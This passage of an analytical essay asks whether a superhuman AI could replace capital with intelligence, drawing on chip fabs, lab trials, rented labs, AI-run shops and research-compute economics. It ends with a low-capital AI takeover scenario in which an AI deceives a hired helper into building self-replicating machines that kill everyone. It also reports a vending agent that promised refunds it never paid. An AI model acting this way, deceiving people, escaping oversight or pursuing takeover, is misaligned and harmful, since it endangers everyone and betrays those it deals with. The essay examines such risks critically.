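hours waiting and being processed, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 90% of the time, a one-hour job takes ten hours. If it is busy half the time, the job takes two. Real plants schedule their work better than this, and engineers usually estimate that a wafer spends a third to a half of its time in production actually in a machine. Removing every queue would therefore cut 15 weeks to somewhere between five and eight. Getting to one week would require faster machines or a simpler chip.

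A superhuman AI could probably schedule a plant better than people do, using intelligence to save time. The other way to shorten the queues is to buy more machines and leave them idle more often, but these machines are extremely expensive. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In 2025 it sold 48 for about €11.6 billion, or roughly €240 million each. Its newest type costs around $380 million, and assembling one takes about 250 engineers six months.

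In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, put the cost of three plants in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. In 2025 it raised its total planned spending there to $165 billion, which includes three more plants. Construction of the first plant began in 2021, and volume production started in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

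TSMC had made these chips in Taiwan for years and had plenty of money, but its Arizona plant was still slow to build. In 2023 the company postponed production because it couldn't find enough local workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Some of the delay was avoidable, though. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. An AI that removed every avoidable delay might save a year or two, but it would still need builders, machines and about $22 billion.

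Chipmaking is much weaker evidence for the argument about retooling. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. In 2024 it made nearly 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers, mostly by changing the masks, the stencils that determine the pattern of each layer. An AI that needed its own chip could order it from TSMC, as Apple does, if it had the money and TSMC had room. It would need to build or rebuild a plant only if the chip required a process that no existing plant uses, or if it needed far more chips than existing plants could make.

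### A few items instead of millions

Another reply to the pencil argument, from a commenter on *Contra EY*, is that making a handful of pencils is much easier than setting up the entire pencil industry. An AI might need only a few specialised machines, perhaps to build better ones. The commenter suspects that equipment for building at the scale of molecules would be too big for a home workshop but would not have to be as big as the Large Hadron Collider.

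In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites tested how much this depends on what is already on sale by trying to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He collected iron ore from a mine, smelted it, and made a plastic case. The project took nine months and cost £1,187.54, compared with £3.94 for a toaster from a shop. When he plugged his toaster into the mains, it worked for about five seconds. Someone who could buy wire, steel and plastic could have made a working toaster in a weekend.

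Simple chips can be made with little capital. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, then a student, used second-hand and improvised equipment in his parents' garage to make a chip with 1,200 transistors, about half as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. Designers can also share a wafer and split its cost, which lets a hobbyist get a simple chip made on an older process for a few hundred dollars. But a leading AI chip in 2024 had 208 billion transistors, of a kind that nobody can make in a garage.

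ASML's EUV machines show that products made in small numbers can still be expensive. The company sells only a few dozen a year, but each has more than 100,000 parts, and the company says that developing them took more than €6 billion and 17 years. Making fewer would hardly make development easier, because even one machine needs mirrors that are smooth to within the width of a few atoms.

So a small order is cheap when tools and materials already on sale can meet the required precision. When they can't, somebody has to make better tools first, and the whole development cost falls on the first one made. The reply also depends on other people keeping the supply chain running. An AI that buys enough graphite for ten pencils doesn't have to own the mine, but it needs the mine as much as a pencil factory does.

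### Skill that nobody wrote down

TSMC had to send technicians to Arizona as well as manuals, because installing the equipment takes tacit skill, practical ability that written instructions do not fully convey. In *The TEA Set*, the best-known study of how such skill spreads, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian laboratory had built. They were competent physicists, and published papers described the laser.

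None of the laser builders succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who did succeed had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one wasn't enough.

In a later interview with Physics Today, Collins describes one of the missing details. The laser has a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it suddenly. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, with a long lead up to the electrode. But a long lead has a high inductance, which makes the current rise too slowly for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

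This example is less discouraging for a superhuman AI than it first seems. Anyone who knew that the detail mattered could have passed it on in one sentence, and the physics was standard. The time the charge takes to flow grows with the square root of the inductance, so a lead with four times the inductance doubles that time. A better physicist might have thought to calculate how long the lead should be. But the physicists who failed knew about inductance too. A builder without a working example has to guess which of many unmentioned details matter, and the quickest way to find out is often to build something and see it fail.

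Other skills are harder to put into words. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of scientists who do physical work, describes people who judge a problem by sight, touch or smell. One participant couldn't describe how a robot moved. Another said that AI could help plan small pieces of an experiment but not a whole one, because it lacked information about how the stations in that particular laboratory fitted together. Some of the work happens only once, so training an AI to do it wouldn't be worth the effort. These are opinions about present systems from people whose jobs are at stake. A camera and a floor plan might fairly easily supply the missing information about the stations, but they wouldn't improve anyone's manual skill.

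### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI advice helps people who have never learned these skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence modelling how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

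In the trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. There was good reason to expect the AI to help, since OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

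With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices complete a task without AI, this implies that 43% would complete it with AI, with a range from 22% to 79%. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't show whether AI helps novices by a smaller amount, makes no difference or hinders them.

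The AI group did somewhat better along the way, getting further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a procedure should look.

In the internet group, 55% of people managed to grow cells within eight weeks, using videos, search engines and unlimited attempts. Researchers usually learn this from a mentor, and many had assumed that beginners would need one. Some tacit skill can apparently be learned through practice, which takes time and materials but not necessarily a teacher.

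Lack of manual skill explains only part of the poor results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 (21%) finished the task, which seemed to reflect clumsy laboratory work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

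Better advice might therefore have helped a good deal. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had carried it out, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more careful than the rest. The other 59% of those with a workable plan still failed, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded with more practice.

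Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, but as of early November 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models. The old trial also provides little evidence about how well an AI can guide an experienced technician, who would notice more of its mistakes. All the participants had a working laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether an AI could help somebody set one up.

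### Using other people's laboratories

An AI that lacks practical skill and equipment can pay for the use of both at laboratories that work for outside customers. GPT-5 ran its 36,000 protein experiments on robots owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to customers more widely in March 2026. A scientist can describe an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent immediately returns a price. An AI could write that description as easily as a scientist could.

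So far people have remained closely involved. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that staff at Ginkgo and OpenAI chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that she doubts science will ever be able to do without laboratory experiments. She has a commercial interest in this view because Ginkgo sells such experiments, though its customers seem to share it.

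Renting equipment replaces a large fixed cost with a small variable one. In the hypothetical drug search, an AI that had narrowed the field to ten compounds needed $100,000 for tests rather than the millions that a laboratory would cost, because the laboratory's other customers pay for most of it. Renting works for any equipment that many people want to use, so a chip designer doesn't need to own a $22 billion plant. But if the AI needs a machine that nobody else wants, such as a new kind of instrument, it has to pay the full cost.

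### Raising the money

An AI could try to raise money by asking for it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that present systems can persuade strangers to give money, and unlike a canvasser, an AI can talk to thousands of people at once.

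Charitable fundraising is weaker evidence about whether an AI could raise larger sums, because donors don't expect their money back, while banks and investors want to see accounts and know whom to sue. Investors will sometimes pay for talent and a plan, as when Periodic Labs raised $300 million before it had a product, but those investors could meet the founders and look up their careers. An AI can't at present own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to do so for it.

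The chatbot Truth Terminal is an odd exception. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, let it post on social media, and in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen noticed it and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year, somebody launched a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts. The chatbot promoted the cryptocurrency, fans sent it some of the coins, and their price rose until its holdings were worth millions of dollars on paper. The people who gave it money do not seem to have minded that it was a machine. However, Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the chatbot's posts, and thousands of similar projects earned nothing.

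Deception can raise money too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after AI-generated copies of his colleagues told him to on a video call. People planned that fraud, but a superhuman AI could presumably plan one as well. The money would pay for the original thousand-test drug search two and a half times over, but would cover only about a thousandth of the cost of one chip plant.

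### Shops run by AI

An AI could also earn its capital, and several experiments have tested whether current systems can run a small business. In one, Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs physically restocked the shop.

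Over about a month, the shop lost roughly a fifth of its starting $1,000. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes because employees asked for them as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one. At one point it told customers it would put on a blazer and deliver their orders in person.

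In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better software for tracking costs and customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to simple procedures, such as making the model look up costs before it quoted a price. The agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console, which left the business more than $1,000 in debt.

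Simulations have shown quicker progress. In a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since overtaken by newer models, finished with about $8,000 on average. Some of its profit came from promising refunds that it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

In 2026 Andon Labs extended the experiment by renting a real shop in San Francisco for an agent called Luna to run. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. It could therefore get human labour without having a body, at least with help from Andon Labs, which signed the lease and is legally the workers' employer.

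In these experiments, current AI agents earned small sums and directed human workers, but customers easily took advantage of them. A superhuman AI would by definition be better at business than the best human entrepreneurs, so the experiments are weak evidence of how it would do. The best entrepreneurs build companies worth billions, but they usually need years to do it, as well as suppliers, staff and customers who are willing to deal with them.

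### What borrowed equipment doesn't change

Suppose the AI in the drug search has earned its $100,000 and sends ten compounds to a contract laboratory. It may have to wait several weeks while the laboratory finishes other customers' work. The laboratory also has to order chemicals, which can take more weeks, before it can begin the three-month tests. The AI might get to the front of the queue by paying more. Large orders are harder to rush. When every advanced chip plant is full, for example, one customer can get more chips only if another gets fewer or somebody builds another plant.

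The owner of the equipment also still controls it, and can refuse an order or stop work halfway through. A laboratory can ask who a customer is and what an experiment is for, and many companies that sell DNA check both the buyer and the sequence.

In 2024, analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, which US rules barred from making advanced chips for Huawei. TSMC traced the design to another Chinese customer, Sophgo, and stopped supplying it. According to outside estimates, TSMC had already made two million or more of the chips. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

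The case suggests that a customer with something to hide can gain a lot from using someone else's equipment before the owner notices. But the customer also left a physical product, and it lost its supplier after investigators took that product apart. An AI that secretly relied on other people's factories would run the same risk with every order, and a finished design wouldn't help it much if deliveries stopped.

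## AI research as a test of the claim

An AI developing a new drug or chip depends on laboratories and factories that other people own. Research on AI itself avoids most of this dependence, because the experiments run on computers and need no patients, rare materials or skilled manual work. If intelligence can replace capital anywhere outside mathematics, it should be able to do so in AI research. But the experiments use a lot of computing power, known as *research compute*, so someone still needs capital to buy the chips.

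### What a training experiment costs

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next token in a text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. A researcher with an idea for improving this process usually tests it by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing their errors.

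Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 calculations. A chip that does 400 trillion a second would finish in about 83 hours, costing about $170 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. With a thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the text, the same experiment would cost about $170 million.

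Developers therefore try most ideas on small models first, but the results don't always hold for large ones. Suppose a change cuts a small model's error by 5%. As computing power C grows, the error falls in proportion to C^(−0.045) with the change and C^(−0.05) without it. The advantage shrinks to 4% at ten times the computing power and 3% at a hundred times. It disappears at about 28,000 times, and at a million times the change raises the error by 2%.

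A careful researcher could run the three smallest sizes, notice that the advantage is shrinking, and drop the idea without doing a large run. Better thinking saves computing power here. But random variation between training runs can easily hide a difference of 1%, and some problems, such as training that suddenly becomes unstable, may appear only in large models.

Some good ideas also help mainly in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. At those rates, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 8-fold over five years for small models and 98-fold for the largest. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers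 may have found such ideas because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for ideas that work in small models, as some university laboratories already do.

Most of the computing power that developers use for research goes on such trials. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which produce the released models. AI development is also expensive. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, and cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models.

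Companies that follow the leaders provide a rough test of how many experiments a good idea can save, since they can read about what has already worked elsewhere. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they prepared to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that this is true of both companies and of OpenAI. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Three companies are a small sample, and published accounts leave out details that a follower has to rediscover, but knowing roughly what works doesn't seem to have spared MiniMax and Z.ai most of the cost of experimenting.

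### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. They looked at how much companies increased compute per researcher as researchers became more expensive relative to compute.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data are patchy. The headcounts include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power a company used to train its models.

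The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw computing power was 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. The estimate fell to −0.10 when researchers were compared instead with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model used, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

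The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies respond by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. That looks like strong substitution, with an elasticity of 2.58. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 380-fold. Each researcher can then run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs 38 times as much relative to wages. If companies could replace experiments with researchers, they would have run fewer experiments per researcher. They ran the same number, so the elasticity is zero.

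A *software intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is possible with an elasticity above 1 if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity below 1, it happens only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers could have started the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

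The sample is too small and the data too rough to choose between the two versions. Using only the years from 2020 onwards lowers the higher estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true figure could easily be below 1. Calculating computing prices differently lowers the higher estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while the original estimate is above it.

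The estimate near zero has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a fixed share of training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the share changed. In the example above, if the largest training runs had grown a thousandfold instead of 380-fold, companies would have cut back on full-size experiments per researcher, and the elasticity would be about 0.2.

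Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that the best remedy is to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves the shortage of research compute to later work.

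### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Tom Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power may not stop a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. He gives his reasons in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he describes as rough. He begins with an objection from researchers at Epoch AI, who pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and experiments had a weight of one half, unlimited thinking could make progress only about six times faster.

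Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. If that is right, replacing ordinary researchers with excellent humans would speed up progress about as much as the manufacturing figure allows for unlimited superhuman thought.

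Davidson also argues that the supply of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are the ones close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that, if so, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size, yet progress has not slowed.

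Finally, he thinks AI developers can make progress in several ways, including running smaller experiments, designing better ones and improving the software around existing models. A shortage of computing power would have to block all of these to stop progress. Fast AI systems might also adapt their research to their existing chips in days or weeks instead of years, so the higher long-run elasticity could apply almost immediately.

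Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He gives a 10–40% chance that within a year, efficiency gains alone could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

His point about extrapolation is convincing, but it makes every estimate less reliable, including his own. The sixfold figure is a median of eight guesses. If many new ideas pay off mainly in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then growth in computing power may have produced much of the progress of the past ten years that Davidson credits to algorithms. Before AI researchers could rely on smaller experiments, they would also have to check them against large ones, which can take months to run.

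Another difficulty, peculiar to this field, is that AI systems doing the research run on the same kind of chips as their experiments, so the two compete for computing power. Davidson mentions that unlimited AI systems could in principle work through an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning alone, so thought could fully replace the computing power used for experiments, but he says this wouldn't be feasible in practice. It would also take far more chips than running the experiment. Developers already have to divide their chips between running AI systems and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

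Davidson's side has a good reply to anyone who thinks AI research is already close to its maximum pace. A company with today's chips, but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and were no better than the average researcher, would presumably make much slower progress than the real AI companies. It would be a strange coincidence if extra speed and talent stopped helping at just the level people have reached. Sceptics can answer that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. This shows that computing power is already scarce, but it doesn't show how much more progress better thinking could get from the same chips.

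### What developers measured in 2026

AI systems now do very well on research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic reports that one of its models made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast. Yet the company has not seen a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

These findings are compatible because how much faster a program can get depends on how slow it was at the start, and developers have already tuned the code they use for their own large models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. They also describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human experts need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first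 improvements more cheaply, but almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars.

Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even if the figure were right, in the two-input formula with equal weights, four times the thinking would raise output only 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 2-fold at 1 and 2.25-fold at 2. Even an optimist would therefore expect only about a doubling from today's systems, so the absence of a sustained doubling is weak evidence about the elasticity.

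Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if developers stopped adding staff and computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to still better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so each doubling of efficiency requires about a doubling of research effort. Doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research productivity, which they put at about 15% more productivity per point.

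To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if the first model made no difference to productivity and the second quadrupled it, the gain is only about 9% per point. An extra 4.5 points would then raise productivity by about 50%, which isn't enough to produce the next doubling. They conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the effect is getting stronger.

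The gap between 9% and 15% is small given how uncertain the inputs are. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so if nearly all of a fourfold gain came in the last nine or ten points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold. If the staff overestimated their gains, though, the true rate is lower. The calculation helps identify what developers should measure, but as Cunningham and colleagues say, it can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

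The calculation also leaves out money. A more capable AI can earn more or attract more investment, which pays for more chips. Progress could therefore accelerate even if thought never replaced computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower, and it depends on other people's consent. They cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

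### Papers that their judges rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that, unlike making code run faster, has no clear score. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

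The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

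Neither agent ran out of money, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so better judgment would have helped them more than a larger budget. A superhuman AI would by definition have that judgment, and might then be limited by experiments instead. The study is therefore good evidence that the agents it tested couldn't replace researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether a much better researcher could manage without computing power. It is also small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since overtaken both models in the study.

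AI developers' spending is evidence against the idea that intelligence will soon replace hardware. Their planned spending on computing has kept rising, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If developers expected smarter systems to make most of their chips unnecessary, they would have less reason to buy so many.

But they also need chips to serve customers and to run the AI systems that do the thinking. If the elasticity is above 1, spending should even rise as computing power gets cheaper, because companies can easily replace researchers with it and so buy more. Developers also plan around the systems they expect over the next few years. They can only guess how an AI far more intelligent than today's would use a fixed number of chips, since nobody has seen one do it.

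### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The problems that remain are harder, even for an AI. He also argues that every part of the process has to speed up, including mining, energy and factory construction, or the slowest part will hold back the rest.

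He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will stay steep. A well-known 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

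The argument about linear gains depends heavily on the choice of units. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives odds of about 100 to 1, so the odds grow exponentially as the rating rises steadily. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right unit for intelligence. The relevant measure is how much more research the better system can do.

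Diminishing returns are a stronger objection but not a decisive one, because models of self-improvement can include them. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold already does, since it uses the rate at which extra effort has improved algorithms in recent years, when the easiest ideas were presumably running out. Whether AI can make up for the growing difficulty depends on the size of both effects. Thorstad is right that people who predict an explosion need evidence for it, and for now the estimate of 9% supports him because it is below the 15% threshold.

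His argument also concerns very large, sustained growth. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. An acceleration that faded after a tenfold or hundredfold gain in efficiency would contradict the hypothesis he attacks, but it could still produce a system that outperforms people at most cognitive work.

### The need for practice

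In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would make it good at much else. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests while learning little about the world outside.

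Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because the data it would need don't exist.

He doesn't think simulation would fill the gap either, because the AI would have to know what success looks like in a job it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he says, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automated grader accepts. And some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that isn't on sale, and the customers may not know themselves.

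This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could emerge from a sealed data centre as an expert in everything, but a weaker one against the idea that it could emerge able to learn very quickly. People regularly become competent at jobs that didn't exist when they were born, after far less practice than current models need. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn on the job from very few examples, and so become useful in many other fields.

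Reed considers this possibility but argues that the AI couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong. Developers could hold back whole categories of games, scientific datasets and programming languages from training, then see how quickly the system learned each one. The results might not carry over perfectly to running a company or negotiating a contract, but the same is true of a person's education. A fast learner would still need to deal with some real customers, make some real mistakes and wait for people to respond.

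A company can also overcome the shortage of practice data more easily than an isolated AI can. Developers already sell their systems to businesses, and can learn from the work those systems do when customers agree to share the data. Reed expects data owners to gain bargaining power as a result, and thinks AI companies might enter some industries themselves to get practice data. An AI working in secret would have neither option unless it could find customers who didn't know what they were hiring.

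## The argument that an AI could take over with little capital

In a *low-capital takeover*, an AI gains control of the world while owning little money or equipment. Yudkowsky described the best-known scenario in 2022, in a list of reasons he expects superhuman AI to be lethal. In the passage, which *Contra EY* quotes, an AI with internet access orders custom proteins from commercial suppliers and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds better machines than proteins alone could make. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at about the same moment.

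The proteins and the helper might cost a few thousand dollars. Everything after that is free, because the machines build one another. Starting from one machine as heavy as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, 80 doublings would produce a million tonnes of machines. At one doubling a day, that would take less than three months if energy and materials never ran short.

The story ends in a takeover only if four things are true:

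1. Some technology would give whoever had it enough power to defeat everyone else.
2. A superhuman AI could design it with little or no testing.
3. The AI could get it built using services that anyone can buy.
4. Nobody would notice and respond in time.

The claim that an AI could start by buying services is the easiest to accept, since an AI can already rent laboratories and pay people, though suppliers can refuse. But bought services cover only the first steps. No company sells the machines needed later, so each generation of machines would have to build the next, and a flaw in one could ruin every later one.

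### Whether there is anything to find

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is roughly that some possible technology would devastate civilisation by default once people discovered it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks the narrower question of whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one so far. Nielsen stresses that this is a question about the universe and technology, and not specifically about AI. A superhuman AI might quickly find a recipe that people would have missed for centuries, but only if one exists.

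The capital an AI would need to build a nuclear weapon depends largely on the cost of the nuclear material. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. Nielsen reports that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs, but that nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the material is so hard to get. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, and more than nine tenths of that went on building factories and producing the material. A superhuman AI that supplied the finished weapon design free would have saved less than a tenth of the money, unless it had also found a cheaper way to make the material.

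Bostrom asks readers to imagine that common materials had been enough to build a nuclear bomb. Physicists in the 1930s had no guarantee that they weren't, and greater intelligence would not have changed the physics. People have invented many things without finding a way to cause such destruction with common materials, which is somewhat reassuring. But this is limited evidence about what a superhuman AI would find, because it could search among technologies that people haven't reached.

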